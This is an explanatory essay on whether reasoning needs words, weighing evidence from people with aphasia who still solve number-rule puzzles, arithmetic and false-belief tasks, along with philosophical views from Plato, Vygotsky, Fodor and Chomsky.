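# What aphasia and absent inner monologue show about whether reasoning needs words

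## What it means to say that reasoning needs words

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people reason in words. Many people experience their own thinking as silent talk, and some philosophers have concluded that complex thought happens in a natural language such as English. Others hold that people think in some other form and use language mainly to communicate the results. Researchers can test these views by studying people who have lost language through brain damage, because a few of them still reason well.

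One of them, G.S., is a 50-year-old man with extensive damage to the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas lie. He cannot reliably work out who splashed whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin." Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave him 40 puzzles on paper. Each showed a list of numbers next to the list it turned into, and G.S. had to find the rule. In one puzzle of this kind, 5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7. The rule might be to copy the last number to the front, or to copy the largest number to the front. A new list can show which rule is right, because 8, 6, 3 becomes 3, 8, 6, 3 under the first rule and 8, 8, 6, 3 under the second. G.S. found 39 of the 40 rules, and his performance did not differ reliably from that of people of similar age without brain damage.

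G.S. can solve such a puzzle even though he cannot handle a five-word sentence. His success is strong evidence against one reading of the idea that reasoning needs words, that solving the puzzle means building English sentences in one's head. But he had spoken English for decades before his injury, so his success doesn't show whether a child could learn to reason without any language. It also doesn't show whether words help people reason when they still have them.

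### Natural language, inner speech and the language of thought

A natural language is a set of words, and a grammar for combining them, that a community speaks, signs or writes. It does not have to use sound. Wilson (2025), in *Acquired Language Disorders*, notes that damage to the brain's language areas causes much the same disorders in people who sign as in people who speak.

Inner speech, also called the inner voice or inner monologue, is the experience of silently speaking or hearing words in one's head. Verbal thought is thinking carried out in the words or grammar of a natural language, whether or not the thinker experiences it as speech. Either may occur without the other. In *Thinking and Speaking* (1934), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the example of someone silently reciting a poem learned by heart, who has inner speech but is perhaps not thinking. Conversely, the mind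 might use sentence structures without producing any experience of words. Someone's report of having no inner voice therefore does not show that their thinking is non-verbal.

A language of thought is a hypothetical mental code, with parts and structure, in which thinking happens and which need not be any natural language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor published the first book-length treatment of the idea in 1975. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the code to a computer's machine language and explains the main arguments for it. One argument starts from a pattern that philosophers call systematicity. A mind that can represent *a* standing in relation *R* to *b* can also represent *b* standing in *R* to *a*, so anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. Fodor explains this pattern by proposing that thoughts have separable parts that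 can trade places. A related argument starts from productivity. People have a finite number of concepts but seem able to think an unlimited number of new thoughts, which suggests that they combine concepts using rules that can be applied repeatedly. Critics answer that memory and lifespan are finite, so nobody has direct evidence of unlimited thought.

Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, lists Fodor's reasons for thinking that the code is not a natural language such as English. Animals and infants think before or without speech. A child learning a first language must also form guesses about it, and those guesses require some medium. If the child had to learn that medium too, learning it would require another medium, and so on without end. Fodor concluded that the code must be innate. Kean and colleagues add that a resemblance between thoughts and sentences proves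 little, since computer programs and melodies also consist of small parts arranged in a hierarchy.

So someone can believe in a language of thought and still deny that people think in words. Adams goes further and treats preserved reasoning in aphasia as empirical support for Fodor's code. This inference seems too quick, because such cases can show that reasoning does not take place in English without showing what form it takes instead. Kean and colleagues list several candidates besides a symbolic code, such as spatial models of the situation and stored templates of familiar events.

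### Four claims about reasoning and words

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, sort existing proposals by how much of thought depends on language, whether language is necessary or only helpful, whether the dependence involves features of all languages or of particular ones, and whether it holds only while the mind develops or also in adults. The evidence is easier to weigh if we separate three claims from this range and add one about self-report.

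The medium claim is that the steps from premises to conclusion are steps in a natural language. It can cover all reasoning or only one kind, such as logic or arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues infer from it that the brain's language system should be active whenever people do that kind of reasoning, and that people who have lost language should be unable to do it. Brain scans can test the first prediction, and studies of people with aphasia can test the second. Hope Kean, who led the study of G.S., told PsyPost (*Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*) that imaging could show whether language areas take part in logical reasoning, while the aphasia cases addressed the stronger causal question of whether reasoning requires an intact language system.

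According to the tool claim, reasoning can run without words but goes better with them. A person might repeat an intermediate result to remember it, or look at nine objects and remember only the word "nine". Michalowski (2026), in *Separating logic and language*, an article from the institute where Kean works, grants that some people find it useful to talk through their problems. G.S.'s case cannot refute the tool claim, because someone who can reason without words might still reason better with them. Experiments that test the claim occupy people's inner speech, for instance by having them repeat syllables, and measure whether their problem-solving suffers more than it does under an equally hard task without words. Even if words do help, the benefit may come from having symbols of some kind and not from language in particular, since, as Fedorenko and colleagues point out, the numeral 9 compresses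 nine objects as well as the word does.

The acquisition claim is that children may need language to form certain concepts or learn certain patterns of inference, but can then use these without language. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children or non-human primates did better on some problems about relations after learning a word or symbol for a concept such as "same". Studies of adults with aphasia provide almost no evidence about this claim, because these adults learned to reason long before they lost language, and Kean and colleagues exclude childhood learning from their conclusions. The relevant evidence comes from people who grew up with little access to a language and from infants who do not yet speak. Hardly anyone disputes a weaker version of the claim, that much of what people know reached them through other people's words, so a child cut off from language misses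 a great deal of information. Missing this information could hold back reasoning even if no reasoning happens in words.

The report claim, that people can tell in words how they reasoned, is independent of the other three. A person could think in sentences and still give a false account of what led to a decision, or solve a problem without words and describe the solution correctly afterwards. G.S. could not explain his rules in grammatical sentences, but he drew diagrams of some of them, including one that reverses a list. To test the report claim, researchers need independent knowledge of what determined a choice to compare with what the person says. The same question arises for a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text an AI language model writes before its final answer. A trace is faithful if it correctly states what determined the answer.

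### The main positions

A famous early statement of the idea that thinking is inward talk comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes thinking as a conversation in which the soul asks itself questions and answers them. The answer it settles on when it stops doubting is its opinion, which Socrates defines as talk held "in silence with oneself" (Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation). Socrates also warns that he does not know this to be true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts Plato among the predecessors of the language of thought, the idea that people think in a universal mental code. *Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"* objects to that reading, and to the modern habit of placing the dialogue in a private inner space. On its face, the passage describes a conversation, which fits verbal thought more easily than it fits a universal code.

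Vygotsky asked where inner speech comes from. The American psychologist John Watson had equated thought with soundless speech and supposed that children pass from talking to whispering to inner speech. Vygotsky found that young children's whispering has almost the same structure as their ordinary talk, and concluded that the link was instead the way small children talk aloud to themselves while they act. At first this talk accompanies what they are doing, and later they use it to plan. In his account, speech first serves contact with others, then guides the child's own behaviour while still audible, and finally becomes silent.

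Vygotsky drew thought and speech as two overlapping circles. The overlap is verbal thought, and a "vast area" of thought lies outside it, including the practical thinking behind the use of tools. In a later chapter of the same book, which another translation calls *Thinking and Speech*, he argued that studying thinking and speech separately cannot explain verbal thought, just as knowing that hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a flame cannot explain why water puts out fire. He took the meaning of a word as the smallest unit that keeps the character of the whole, because a meaning belongs to the word and is also a generalisation, which is an act of thought. So Vygotsky held the medium claim for only one region of adult thinking, along with a strong form of the acquisition claim, that a child's intellectual growth depends on mastering language.

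Asoulin (2016), in *Language as an instrument of thought*, names Donald Davidson, Michael Dummett and John McDowell as defenders of the view that all thought requires language. Animal cognition is the obvious difficulty for this view. Asoulin notes that birds and insects learn the times of daily feedings and keep track of their own position as they move.

Peter Carruthers has defended a narrower view that avoids this problem. He supposes that the mind has specialised systems, such as one for the geometry of a room and one for colour, and that people use sentences to join their outputs. The thought that a toy is to the left of the blue wall would combine outputs from both. Carruthers claims only that human minds happen to work this way, not that all thought must, and the sentences need not be conscious. *Thought, language, and the argument from explicitness* objects that whatever carries a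 thought must make its content explicit, and that natural languages do not. The words "this happy child" leave open which child the speaker means, although the speaker's own thought does not. This is a good objection to the idea that ordinary spoken sentences carry thoughts. It is weaker if, as Carruthers proposes, the sentences that join the outputs are more abstract structures in which grammar has already resolved some of the ambiguity, though grammar alone cannot determine which child the speaker means.

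Noam Chomsky's position is easy to confuse with Carruthers's. Chomsky has long argued that language serves thought more than communication, partly because so much of it is ambiguous, which makes it harder for listeners to understand. Asoulin defends a view of this type and distinguishes a weak form, in which people use language mainly to express thoughts, from a strong form, in which language gives some thoughts their structure. By "language" he means the underlying capacity to build structures inside structures, not English or Italian. He denies that a natural language is the medium of thought or that thought in general requires one. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull makes the related argument that language creates thoughts, chiefly for communicating with oneself.

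It is unclear whether G.S.'s case counts against this view. A defender could reply that his capacity for building structures is intact and has only lost its connection to words. This reply is coherent, but a structure-building capacity that survives the loss of grammar in speaking, listening, reading and writing looks a lot like Fodor's language of thought. The reply also means that tests of language can no longer count against the view.

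Fedorenko and colleagues defend the opposite position, that language is mainly a means of communication. They cite preserved reasoning in aphasia and brain scans in which the language areas stay largely quiet during reasoning. They also argue that languages have features that make sentences easier to produce and understand. For example, frequent words tend to be short, and word order tends to keep related words close together. They respond to Chomsky's point about ambiguity by arguing that it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know, whereas thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the people who have them. They conclude that no form of thinking tested so far requires words or syntax in mature brains, but they regard the evidence on whether language helps thinking as complex and controversial, and they consider language central to passing on knowledge. The philosopher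 Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that they go too far, and the psychologist Gary Lupyan holds that language continues to augment thinking in adults.

### Aphasia and the logic of dissociations

Aphasia is the loss or impairment, after brain damage, of language a person had already acquired. Stroke is the most common cause. Aphasia can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing in any combination. Wilson distinguishes it from disorders of hearing and of control over the speech muscles, which can leave language intact. Agrammatism is a form of aphasia that severely damages the ability to build or understand grammatical sentences, though knowledge of single words may survive. Adams quotes Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal's caution that complete loss of grammar is very rare and that most people diagnosed with agrammatism can still manage simple sentences.

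That caution matters because a little remaining grammar might be enough to reason with. Researchers therefore test grammar with sentences whose roles can be reversed. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, so only the grammar shows who killed whom. The patient hears or reads one of them and points to one of two pictures. A patient who guesses will be right about half the time. Testers use equal numbers of active and passive sentences so that a patient who always takes the first noun to be the killer will also score half, getting every active sentence right and every passive one wrong.

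A patient who scores at that level and still reasons normally shows a dissociation, in which one ability is gone and another remains. If a kind of reasoning requires grammar, nobody can do it without grammar, so one person who does is a counterexample. A correlation between losing grammar and losing reasoning, however, does not establish that one depends on the other. Suppose that two neighbouring patches of brain do separate jobs, one handling grammar and the other number puzzles. Of ten stroke patients, five lose both patches, one loses only the grammar patch, one loses only the puzzle patch, and three lose neither. Five of the six patients without grammar then fail the puzzles, compared with one of the four who have it. The correlation between the two losses is high, about 0.58, because five of the strokes were large enough to hit both patches. The patient who lost grammar but can still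 do the puzzles shows that they do not depend on it.

Wilson says that strokes often damage several brain networks at once and that striking dissociations are not the norm. This is why Kean and colleagues consider dissociations more informative than associations. Associations still count as evidence, though a correlation alone cannot establish that reasoning requires language. If language and reasoning always failed together, across many patients with damage in different places, it would be harder to believe that each stroke had happened to damage two separate networks.

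A dissociation can mislead too, if the task the patient fails is simply harder than the one they pass. That explanation seems weak for G.S., since most adults would find the sentence about the diver far easier than the number puzzles. Researchers usually guard against this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which other people show the reverse pattern. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with brain damage who struggle to reason and solve problems but seem to have full command of language. These cases are also evidence against the separate idea that language is enough to make a person reason well.

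What people can do may differ from what they usually do. After his injury, G.S. might have begun solving puzzles in a way that healthy people never use. His case would still refute the claim that such reasoning requires grammar, but it would not show that other people solve the same puzzles without words. To find that out, researchers have to study people whose language is intact.

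## Patients who lost grammar but could still reason about causes, beliefs and numbers

Researchers had studied patients like G.S. for more than two decades before his case appeared in 2026. In 2000 Rosemary Varley, a specialist in language disorders, and the psychologist Michael Siegal described S.A., a retired police officer with severe damage to the language areas on the left side of his brain. Unlike most people with agrammatism, S.A. could not express even a simple proposition in speech or writing, and he could not tell whether a sentence was grammatical. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues gave him 100 spoken sentences like "The man killed the lion", and he chose the right picture for 49, no better than guessing. He still understood many single words, matching 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture, but he could not name any of 60 pictures aloud.

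### Causes and hypotheses

Varley and Siegal used pictures to test whether S.A. could reason about causes. Each card showed an event on the left, such as a car that had crashed into a tree, and three pictures on the right, such as an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. S.A. had to point to the likely cause. All three pictures had some connection with the scene, so he could not find the answer by association alone. Three practice cards included the word "Why?", and he then worked through 15 test cards with no further instructions. In a second task, from a standard adult intelligence test, he arranged drawings to tell a sensible story. Adams reports that he scored higher than about 84% of the reference group.

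In 2001 Varley, Siegal and Want described a second patient, M.R., whose speech after a stroke consisted of stock phrases and fragments. He also scored at chance on sentences like the one about the man and the lion. Adams puts M.R.'s results on the causal tests at the 64th percentile.

These tests use familiar events, so a patient might pass by remembering that drunk drivers crash rather than by reasoning. Varley (2002), in *Science without grammar*, gave both men a harder problem that required them to form, test and revise a hypothesis. S.A. did well on all the tasks. M.R. again coped with the causal tasks but did very badly on the hypothesis problem. S.A.'s success is evidence that a person can test hypotheses without being able to put them into sentences. M.R. may have failed because he needed words to keep track of the ideas he had already ruled out, which would support the claim that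 language is a useful tool for reasoning. But his stroke had also damaged structures deep in the brain, including the basal ganglia, which could have harmed his performance for reasons unrelated to language.

### Embedded sentences and false beliefs

There is a more specific reason to think people need grammar to reason about what others believe. Psychologists call the ability to reason about mental states "theory of mind", and they usually test it with false beliefs. Suppose Mary puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and John then moves them to a shelf. Anyone who predicts that Mary will look in the drawer when she comes back has attributed a first-order false belief to her, which is a mistaken belief about the world. Now suppose Mary watched John through the window and he did not notice. John still expects her to look in the drawer because he has a second-order false belief, which is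 a mistaken belief about what someone else believes.

English speakers describe Mary's mistake by putting one sentence inside another, as in "Mary thinks that her keys are in the drawer," which is true even though the inner sentence is false. Linguists call the inner part a complement clause. In *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025) describe the theory that people need this structure to represent false beliefs, because it lets them think about someone else's mistaken view without accepting it. Second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs, would then need two layers, as in "John thinks that Mary thinks that her keys are in the drawer."

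Burnel, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues (2017), in *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults*, distinguish two versions of the theory. In one version, children need embedded sentences to develop an understanding of beliefs. In the other, people continue to need them throughout life. Only the lifelong version implies that adults who lose complement clauses will stop understanding false beliefs, so patients like S.A. can test only that version.

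The usual test question, "What does she think is in the box?", contains the kind of grammar that these patients have lost, so Varley and Siegal taught S.A. to connect two cards with two kinds of answer. He guessed how many balls were in a bag while looking at a card with a thought bubble and the word "think", then counted them while looking at a card with the word "really". In the test, he saw, for example, a pillbox that held buttons, and had to indicate what another person would think was in it and what was really in it. His answers were well above chance, though not perfect. M.R. saw similar cards, with questions such as what a boy thinks he has caught and what he has really caught, and got all five right. If each question had two possible answers, someone guessing would do that about once in 32 attempts.

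The training may have made the test easier to pass without any understanding of beliefs. S.A. could have learned to respond to the "think" card with what a container appears to hold, and to the "really" card with what it actually holds. He would then correctly answer "pills" and "buttons".

Another worry, raised by Adams, is that the patients had to understand the researchers' questions, and perhaps did so by forming English sentences in their heads. Varley told Adams that it took many gestures, drawings and other aids to get the questions across, which would hardly have been necessary if the patients' language had been working normally. Adams accepts that their language is seriously impaired but suggests that the fault could be narrow. Just as a person with dyslexia can see perfectly well, these patients might have most of their grammar and only mix up who did what to whom. This is not very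 plausible for S.A., who also failed to recognise grammatical sentences and could not build a clause.

A third patient, P.H., provides a better test of the theory. *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease* (Bánréti, Hoffmann and Vincze, 2016) cites work by Apperly and colleagues as evidence that second-order reasoning can survive severe agrammatism. P.H., whose case was published in 2006, had trouble with complement clauses and with relative clauses, such as "that the woman kissed" in "the man that the woman kissed". Yet P.H. made almost no errors on first-order false beliefs, or on a second-order task that used no words. An adult who has trouble with "Mary thinks that..." can therefore work out what Mary thinks, and even what John thinks she thinks. But P.H. had kept some relevant vocabulary, and could judge how much certainty different words for mental states imply ("know"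 implies more than "think", for example). The case therefore doesn't show whether people need to know what such words mean in order to reason about beliefs.

Patients with severe aphasia can also work out what someone is trying to tell them. Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, had four of them play a game in which two players each moved a token on a grid of nine squares. Only the sender knew where both tokens had to end up, and could tell the receiver only by moving the sender's own token. According to Adams, one patient communicated successfully in 80% of rounds as the sender and 79% as the receiver. A receiver guessing among nine squares would succeed far less often. The game requires players to recognise each other's intentions, but not to attribute false beliefs, so it bears less on the embedded-sentence theory than P.H.'s results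 do.

### The same structure in sentences and in sums

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison with language, because a calculation can have much the same structure as a sentence. Swapping the nouns in "The man killed the lion" changes who died, just as swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer from 46 to −46. In both cases, a person has to use each part's position to work out its role.

Brackets resemble a clause inside a sentence. In "The man who killed the lion was angry", the clause "who killed the lion" is a unit that describes the man, so the man is angry, even though the sentence ends with "the lion was angry". Someone who calculates 36 ÷ (3 × 2) strictly from left to right ignores a similar unit, dividing 36 by 3 to get 12 and then multiplying by 2 to get 24. The brackets make 3 × 2 a unit, so the right answer is 36 ÷ 6 = 6.

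Varley and colleagues gave both kinds of problem to S.A. and two other men with severe aphasia. S.O. had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics. P.R. could say some stock phrases, such as "I can't", but could not combine phrases into new clauses. All three had had aphasia for at least three years. They did the sums on paper in ordinary digits, without a calculator.

| Test | Score expected from guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
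|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences with reversible roles (of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences with reversible roles (of 100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (of 40) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Subtractions in both orders (of 40) | near 0 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders (of 40) | near 0 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets (of 64) | near 0 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

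None of the three men could reliably tell from a sentence who killed whom, yet they got between 34 and 40 of the 40 reversed subtractions or divisions right. Poor memory does not explain their trouble with sentences, because they could hold enough items in mind to process sentences of that length.

S.O.'s language scores are less clear-cut than the other patients'. He correctly judged whether 35 of 40 sentences were grammatical, so he had kept some knowledge of grammar. He scored only 32 out of 100 on spoken sentences. Guessing would produce a score that low less than once in a thousand attempts, so he seems to have misunderstood the roles in some systematic way. Adams's comparison with dyslexia fits him better than it fits S.A. or P.R., whose judgements of grammar were not reliably better than chance.

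The three men's scores on brackets look weaker than their scores on reversed sums, but most of their mistakes don't seem to have come from ignoring the brackets. The harder expressions had brackets inside brackets, as in 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4], where one has to find 11, then 44, then 6. The men got 52 of their 192 answers wrong, and Varley and colleagues classed only 7 of those as the result of working from left to right. The study gives no scores for people without brain damage, so it is hard to say whether S.A.'s 45 out of 64 is worse than he would have scored before his illness.

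The men could also produce structures, not only interpret them. In one task they had to write ten numbers between 1 and 2, each bigger than the last. In a similar trial, S.O. began with 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, changed the last digit to reach 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding digits. Another trial called for ever smaller numbers, where simply adding a digit at the end would not work. S.A. produced 30 acceptable numbers out of 30, S.O. 29 and P.R. 19. In another task they added brackets to a string of numbers to get different answers, just as 6 + 2 × 5 + 8 can be made to equal 48 or 32. S.A. and S.O. managed this for four of five strings and P.R. for two.

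### Number words and number notation

S.A. probably did not calculate in number words. When Varley and colleagues asked him to match spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to digits, he was right only 46% of the time, but he got 19 of 20 additions right, in a set that included sums as long as 362 + 759. If he had been adding in words, his trouble with them should have caused many more wrong answers. S.O. had trouble with number words too. But P.R. matched spoken numbers to digits perfectly, so a defender of verbal thought could still argue that he kept number words after losing grammar and calculated with them.

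Words seem most likely to matter for multiplication, because children often learn their tables by reciting them. All three men got every item right in the 2, 5 and 10 times tables. They also each got at least 32 of 36 right in the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which they had presumably never learned by heart. They were much slower on these unfamiliar tables (S.A. took 508 seconds, compared with 115 for the easy ones), so they probably still remembered the familiar answers, though Varley and colleagues point out that they could have stored those answers as digits. That explanation fits S.O. less well, because he got only 23 of 36 right in the 7, 8 and 9 times tables, compared with 32 in the unfamiliar ones. He may have stored the school tables as words and become unable to retrieve them reliably, but this is a single result from one man.

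One could also object that digits, operation signs and brackets make up a language of their own, since they have rules for forming expressions whose meaning depends on their structure. Varley and colleagues consider two explanations. People may use one general mechanism to handle structure in both sentences and sums, and brain damage may have stopped these patients from using it for sentences but not for sums. Or adults may have separate mechanisms for language and mathematics. On either explanation, people can work out a sum without translating it into English, so the results count against the view that arithmetic takes place in a natural language, but not against the view that it takes place in some structured code, such as Fodor's proposed language of thought.

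There is some evidence about which of these two explanations is right, but it is ambiguous. Adams describes an attempt to teach P.R. an artificial grammar in which a correct string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's, such as AABB. P.R. rejected some incorrect strings, but he may have done so by counting, and he did not appear to learn the rule. If he had a general mechanism for structure that still worked for brackets, he might have been able to use it here. But he heard the strings, and his injury may have affected how he processed sounds. A later version with coloured shapes had somewhat better results.

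An older study suggests that people with even less language can learn to use a new set of symbols. In 1973 Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack worked with seven people who had global aphasia, which severely affects speaking and understanding. None could understand or produce a simple sentence. Adams reports that they learned to arrange paper shapes that stood for words, and that several reached about 80% accuracy with three-part sentences such as "Andrea stir water". Most also learned a symbol for "not". The ability to combine symbols may survive the loss of English, or the patients may have kept a little of their language ability and found it easier to use with the paper shapes.

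A later attempt to repeat the number tests had mixed results. In *Recursive calculation abilities in agrammatic aphasia*, Bánréti and Mészáros tested a 31-year-old Hungarian engineer with severe agrammatism. He made no errors in simple addition and subtraction, or in finding ever larger numbers below 2. But when he had to subtract or divide numbers in both orders, he got half of the subtractions and two thirds of the divisions wrong, while a teacher without brain damage made no mistakes. There were only six problems of each type. He usually knew what kind of answer to expect, since he marked negative results with a minus sign and saw in two cases out of three that a division would not give a whole number. With brackets, he did the steps in the right order but often miscalculated. He seems to have had more trouble carrying out the calculations than understanding their structure. The case shows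 that arithmetic can be impaired along with grammar, and that Varley's three patients are not a reliable guide to what most people with aphasia can do.

### People who keep embedded sentences and lose track of beliefs

All of these patients lost grammar but kept some form of reasoning, which could happen if belief tasks were simply easier than grammar tests. To address this possibility, Gabso-Rajuan, Balaban and Friedmann (2021), in *Embedding in language and in thinking*, looked for a double dissociation in eight adults who had had strokes. Four had agrammatic aphasia, with particular difficulty embedding sentences. The other four had trouble reasoning about other people's mental states, which the researchers call aTOMia, from the initials of "theory of mind".

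The researchers designed a new test of embedding that patients could not pass by following word order alone. The experimenter might say "Shira said that I love coriander" or "Shira said: I love coriander", and then ask who loves coriander. "I" refers to the experimenter in the first sentence and Shira in the second. Because the words come in nearly the same order, the patient has to work out how the inner clause fits into the sentence. To test second-order reasoning about beliefs, the researchers used 16 stories and four cartoons.

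The four people with agrammatism scored 46% on embedding in sentences and 90% on beliefs, while the four with aTOMia scored 95% and 36%. Because the researchers had sorted the patients by their difficulties, each group was bound to do badly on one test, so the informative results are the two high scores. Each group did well on the test that the other failed, so neither test can simply be a harder version of the other. The 95% score is also evidence that having the grammar for "Mary thinks that..." is not enough to make someone good at working out what Mary thinks.

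The right side of the brain often seems to be involved when people lose the ability to reason about beliefs. In *Theory of mind impairment after right-hemisphere damage* (2016), 17 of 25 Hebrew speakers with right-hemisphere damage had trouble reasoning about beliefs, but all 25 could still embed sentences in their answers. The paper also questions the earlier case studies. Someone may fail to understand "the man that the woman kissed" because "the man" has moved from its usual place after the verb, rather than because the sentence contains a clause. A proper test of the theory needs sentences in which nothing has moved, such as "Mary thinks that it is raining". The coriander sentences meet this condition, and P.H. reportedly had difficulty with complement clauses too.

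Bánréti and colleagues found a similar contrast in Hungarian speakers by asking them about photographs. One showed a girl on bathroom scales, and the question was what she might be thinking of. A full answer would be "She is thinking of how much she may weigh." A man with agrammatic aphasia answered as if he were the girl: "O my God! So much!" Three such patients gave 175 grammatical answers to questions like this. Only 4 described the person's thought from outside in an embedded clause, compared with 45% of the answers from people without brain damage. People with Alzheimer's disease mostly produced well-formed embedded sentences, but more than a third of these attributed thoughts unrelated to the picture.

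This is weaker evidence than the Tel Aviv study. A patient only has to imagine being the girl to exclaim at the number on the scales, and nobody in the picture holds a false belief. Healthy people also answered in the first person almost a third of the time, so the habit is not limited to people who lack the grammar to answer any other way.

A study by Peristeri and colleagues fits the embedded-sentence theory better. They tested 14 Greek speakers with a disease that gradually destroys grammar, and 20 people of similar age and education without it. Everyone watched short silent videos and judged whether the ending made sense. When the right answer depended on a character's false belief, the patients scored 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the comparison group scored 88%. When it depended only on physical causes, both groups scored between 86% and 88%. So the patients could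 follow the videos, and their difficulty was with beliefs.

Patients who were better at repeating sentences with complement clauses also did better on tests of false belief, and this ability accounted for 72% of the variation in their scores. Their ability to repeat other complex sentences of the same length did not predict their scores. Both findings fit what the theory would predict. But working memory and the ability to shift attention, which the disease had also damaged, explained much of the link. Once the researchers took those into account, the ability to repeat complement clauses explained only 19% of the variation on its own.

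The two abilities could also have declined together because the disease was spreading through neighbouring parts of the brain. None of the 14 patients earned more than 10 of 33 points for repeating complement clauses, yet at least one of them scored 80% on false beliefs, within the healthy group's range. If adults could not understand false beliefs without complement clauses, that patient should have failed, as should P.H. and the four people with agrammatism in Tel Aviv. The Greek results better support the weaker claim that losing this part of grammar makes it harder to reason about beliefs. Peristeri and colleagues suggest this might happen because people silently talk themselves through the videos and the disease disrupts that inner speech.

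### Earlier language and remaining words

Like G.S., these patients had learned to reason long before they lost language. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that number words may help children acquire concepts of number, and that grammar might serve as a first model for other structured systems such as mathematics. They conclude only that adults who have already learned mathematics can do it without grammar. The same limit applies to beliefs. Gabso-Rajuan and colleagues cite research by Jill de Villiers and others in which children's understanding of false beliefs depended on their mastery of embedded sentences, and argue that the two abilities become independent once a person has both. If they are right, the embedded-sentence theory could still be true of how children come to understand false beliefs, even though it is false of adults.

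The number of patients is also small. Adams counts fewer than ten in Varley's research and points out that they may have lost their grammar in different ways. If the language tests were sound, a few cases are enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without grammar. Researchers in Israel found the same pattern with different tests, which supports the finding. But researchers choose such patients because they are unusual, so the cases don't show how often people with aphasia reason well.

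The most serious remaining objection concerns the words the patients kept. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that people with agrammatism are the wrong patients to study, because they match single words to pictures well and may still have fairly good inner speech. S.A., S.O. and P.R. all fit this description, scoring between 57 and 66 out of 66 on word-picture matching. Being unable to speak does not rule out inner speech. Peristeri and colleagues cite research in which people with aphasia had better inner speech than spoken speech.

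A string of single words cannot distinguish a man who killed a lion from a lion that killed a man, and it could not represent John's mistake about Mary's belief unless something else supplied the structure. So the fact that these patients still had single words does not support the view that people reason in sentences. It is a stronger objection to the claim that words play no part at all, because a patient could still use a word such as "drawer" to remember where Mary left her keys. The people with global aphasia whom Glass and colleagues studied in 1973 had very few words left, but they could still sort pictures into animals and plants or into things one can and cannot eat. However, sorting pictures takes much less reasoning than following a second-order false belief or solving number puzzles as G.S. did.

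## Logic problems solved by two people with profound aphasia, and what brain scans add

Patients who reason well after losing grammar might still be using the single words they have left, or a method that healthy people never use. Brain scans of healthy adults help test both possibilities because they show whether the language areas are active during reasoning. Kean and colleagues therefore ran two studies with similar puzzles. G.S. and a second man with profound aphasia, S.A., solved them on paper, and 29 adults without brain damage solved them in a scanner.

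### The two patients

S.A. is almost certainly the retired police officer whom Varley and Siegal described in 2000. Varley and colleagues gave his age as 57 in 2005, and traced his brain damage to meningitis and an infection that left pus between the left side of his brain and its covering. Kean, Fung and colleagues' 2024 summary of the newer study, *The Language of Thought is not Language*, describes a 78-year-old former police sergeant who had the same illness 33 years earlier. So the results on causes, sums and logic reported for S.A. should count as one case. G.S., who had a stroke at 48, is a new case.

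The 2024 summary gives both men's language scores. The table sets some of them beside their scores on the two reasoning tests.

| Test | Score expected from guessing | S.A. | G.S. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written active sentences with reversible roles (of 40) | 20 | 34 | 32 |
| Written passive sentences with reversible roles (of 40) | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (of 64) | 32 | 29 | 44 |
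| Judging whether spoken sentences are grammatical (of 64) | 32 | 48 | 36 |
| Matching written words to pictures (of 66) | 16.5 | 53 | 63 |
| Naming pictures of common things (of 20) | near 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Finding number rules | near 0 | 19 of 25 | 39 of 40 |
| Completing patterns (of 30) | 6 or fewer | 25 | 26 |

Both men usually understood active sentences and misunderstood passive ones, so they seem to have assumed that the first noun names the one who acts. They scored even lower on spoken sentences (30 of 80 for S.A. and 22 of 80 for G.S.), but the testers took off points whenever they had to repeat a sentence, so the written scores are easier to interpret.

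The two men differ greatly in the words they can produce. G.S. named 19 of 20 common things, so he might well label parts of a puzzle in his head. S.A. named only one. In 2005 he could still write the names of 24 out of 60 pictures, so he seems to have since lost most of the words he could produce. At 78 he still found most of the number rules. This makes him the better case against the idea that these patients reason with leftover words, though an imperfect one, because he still recognises many words he cannot produce. He correctly judged whether two words had similar meanings 135 times out of 160.

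### Finding rules and completing patterns

Copying a number to the front is one of several kinds of rule that turn 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. If the next list is 8, 6, 3, someone who thinks the rule is to reverse the list and then repeat its new first number at the end will write 3, 6, 8, 3, and someone who thinks it is to put a 7 in front will write 7, 8, 6, 3. The tester said whether the answer was right and then showed another list, so each mistake ruled out a hypothesis.

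Each rule had up to 14 lists, and testing on a rule stopped once the person had answered four in a row correctly. That is unlikely to happen by luck, since the person has to write out the whole list each time. Some rules were arithmetical, such as adding 2 to every number. Others changed the list itself, for example by removing repeated numbers or moving the first three numbers to the end, so that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 4, 5, 1, 2, 3.

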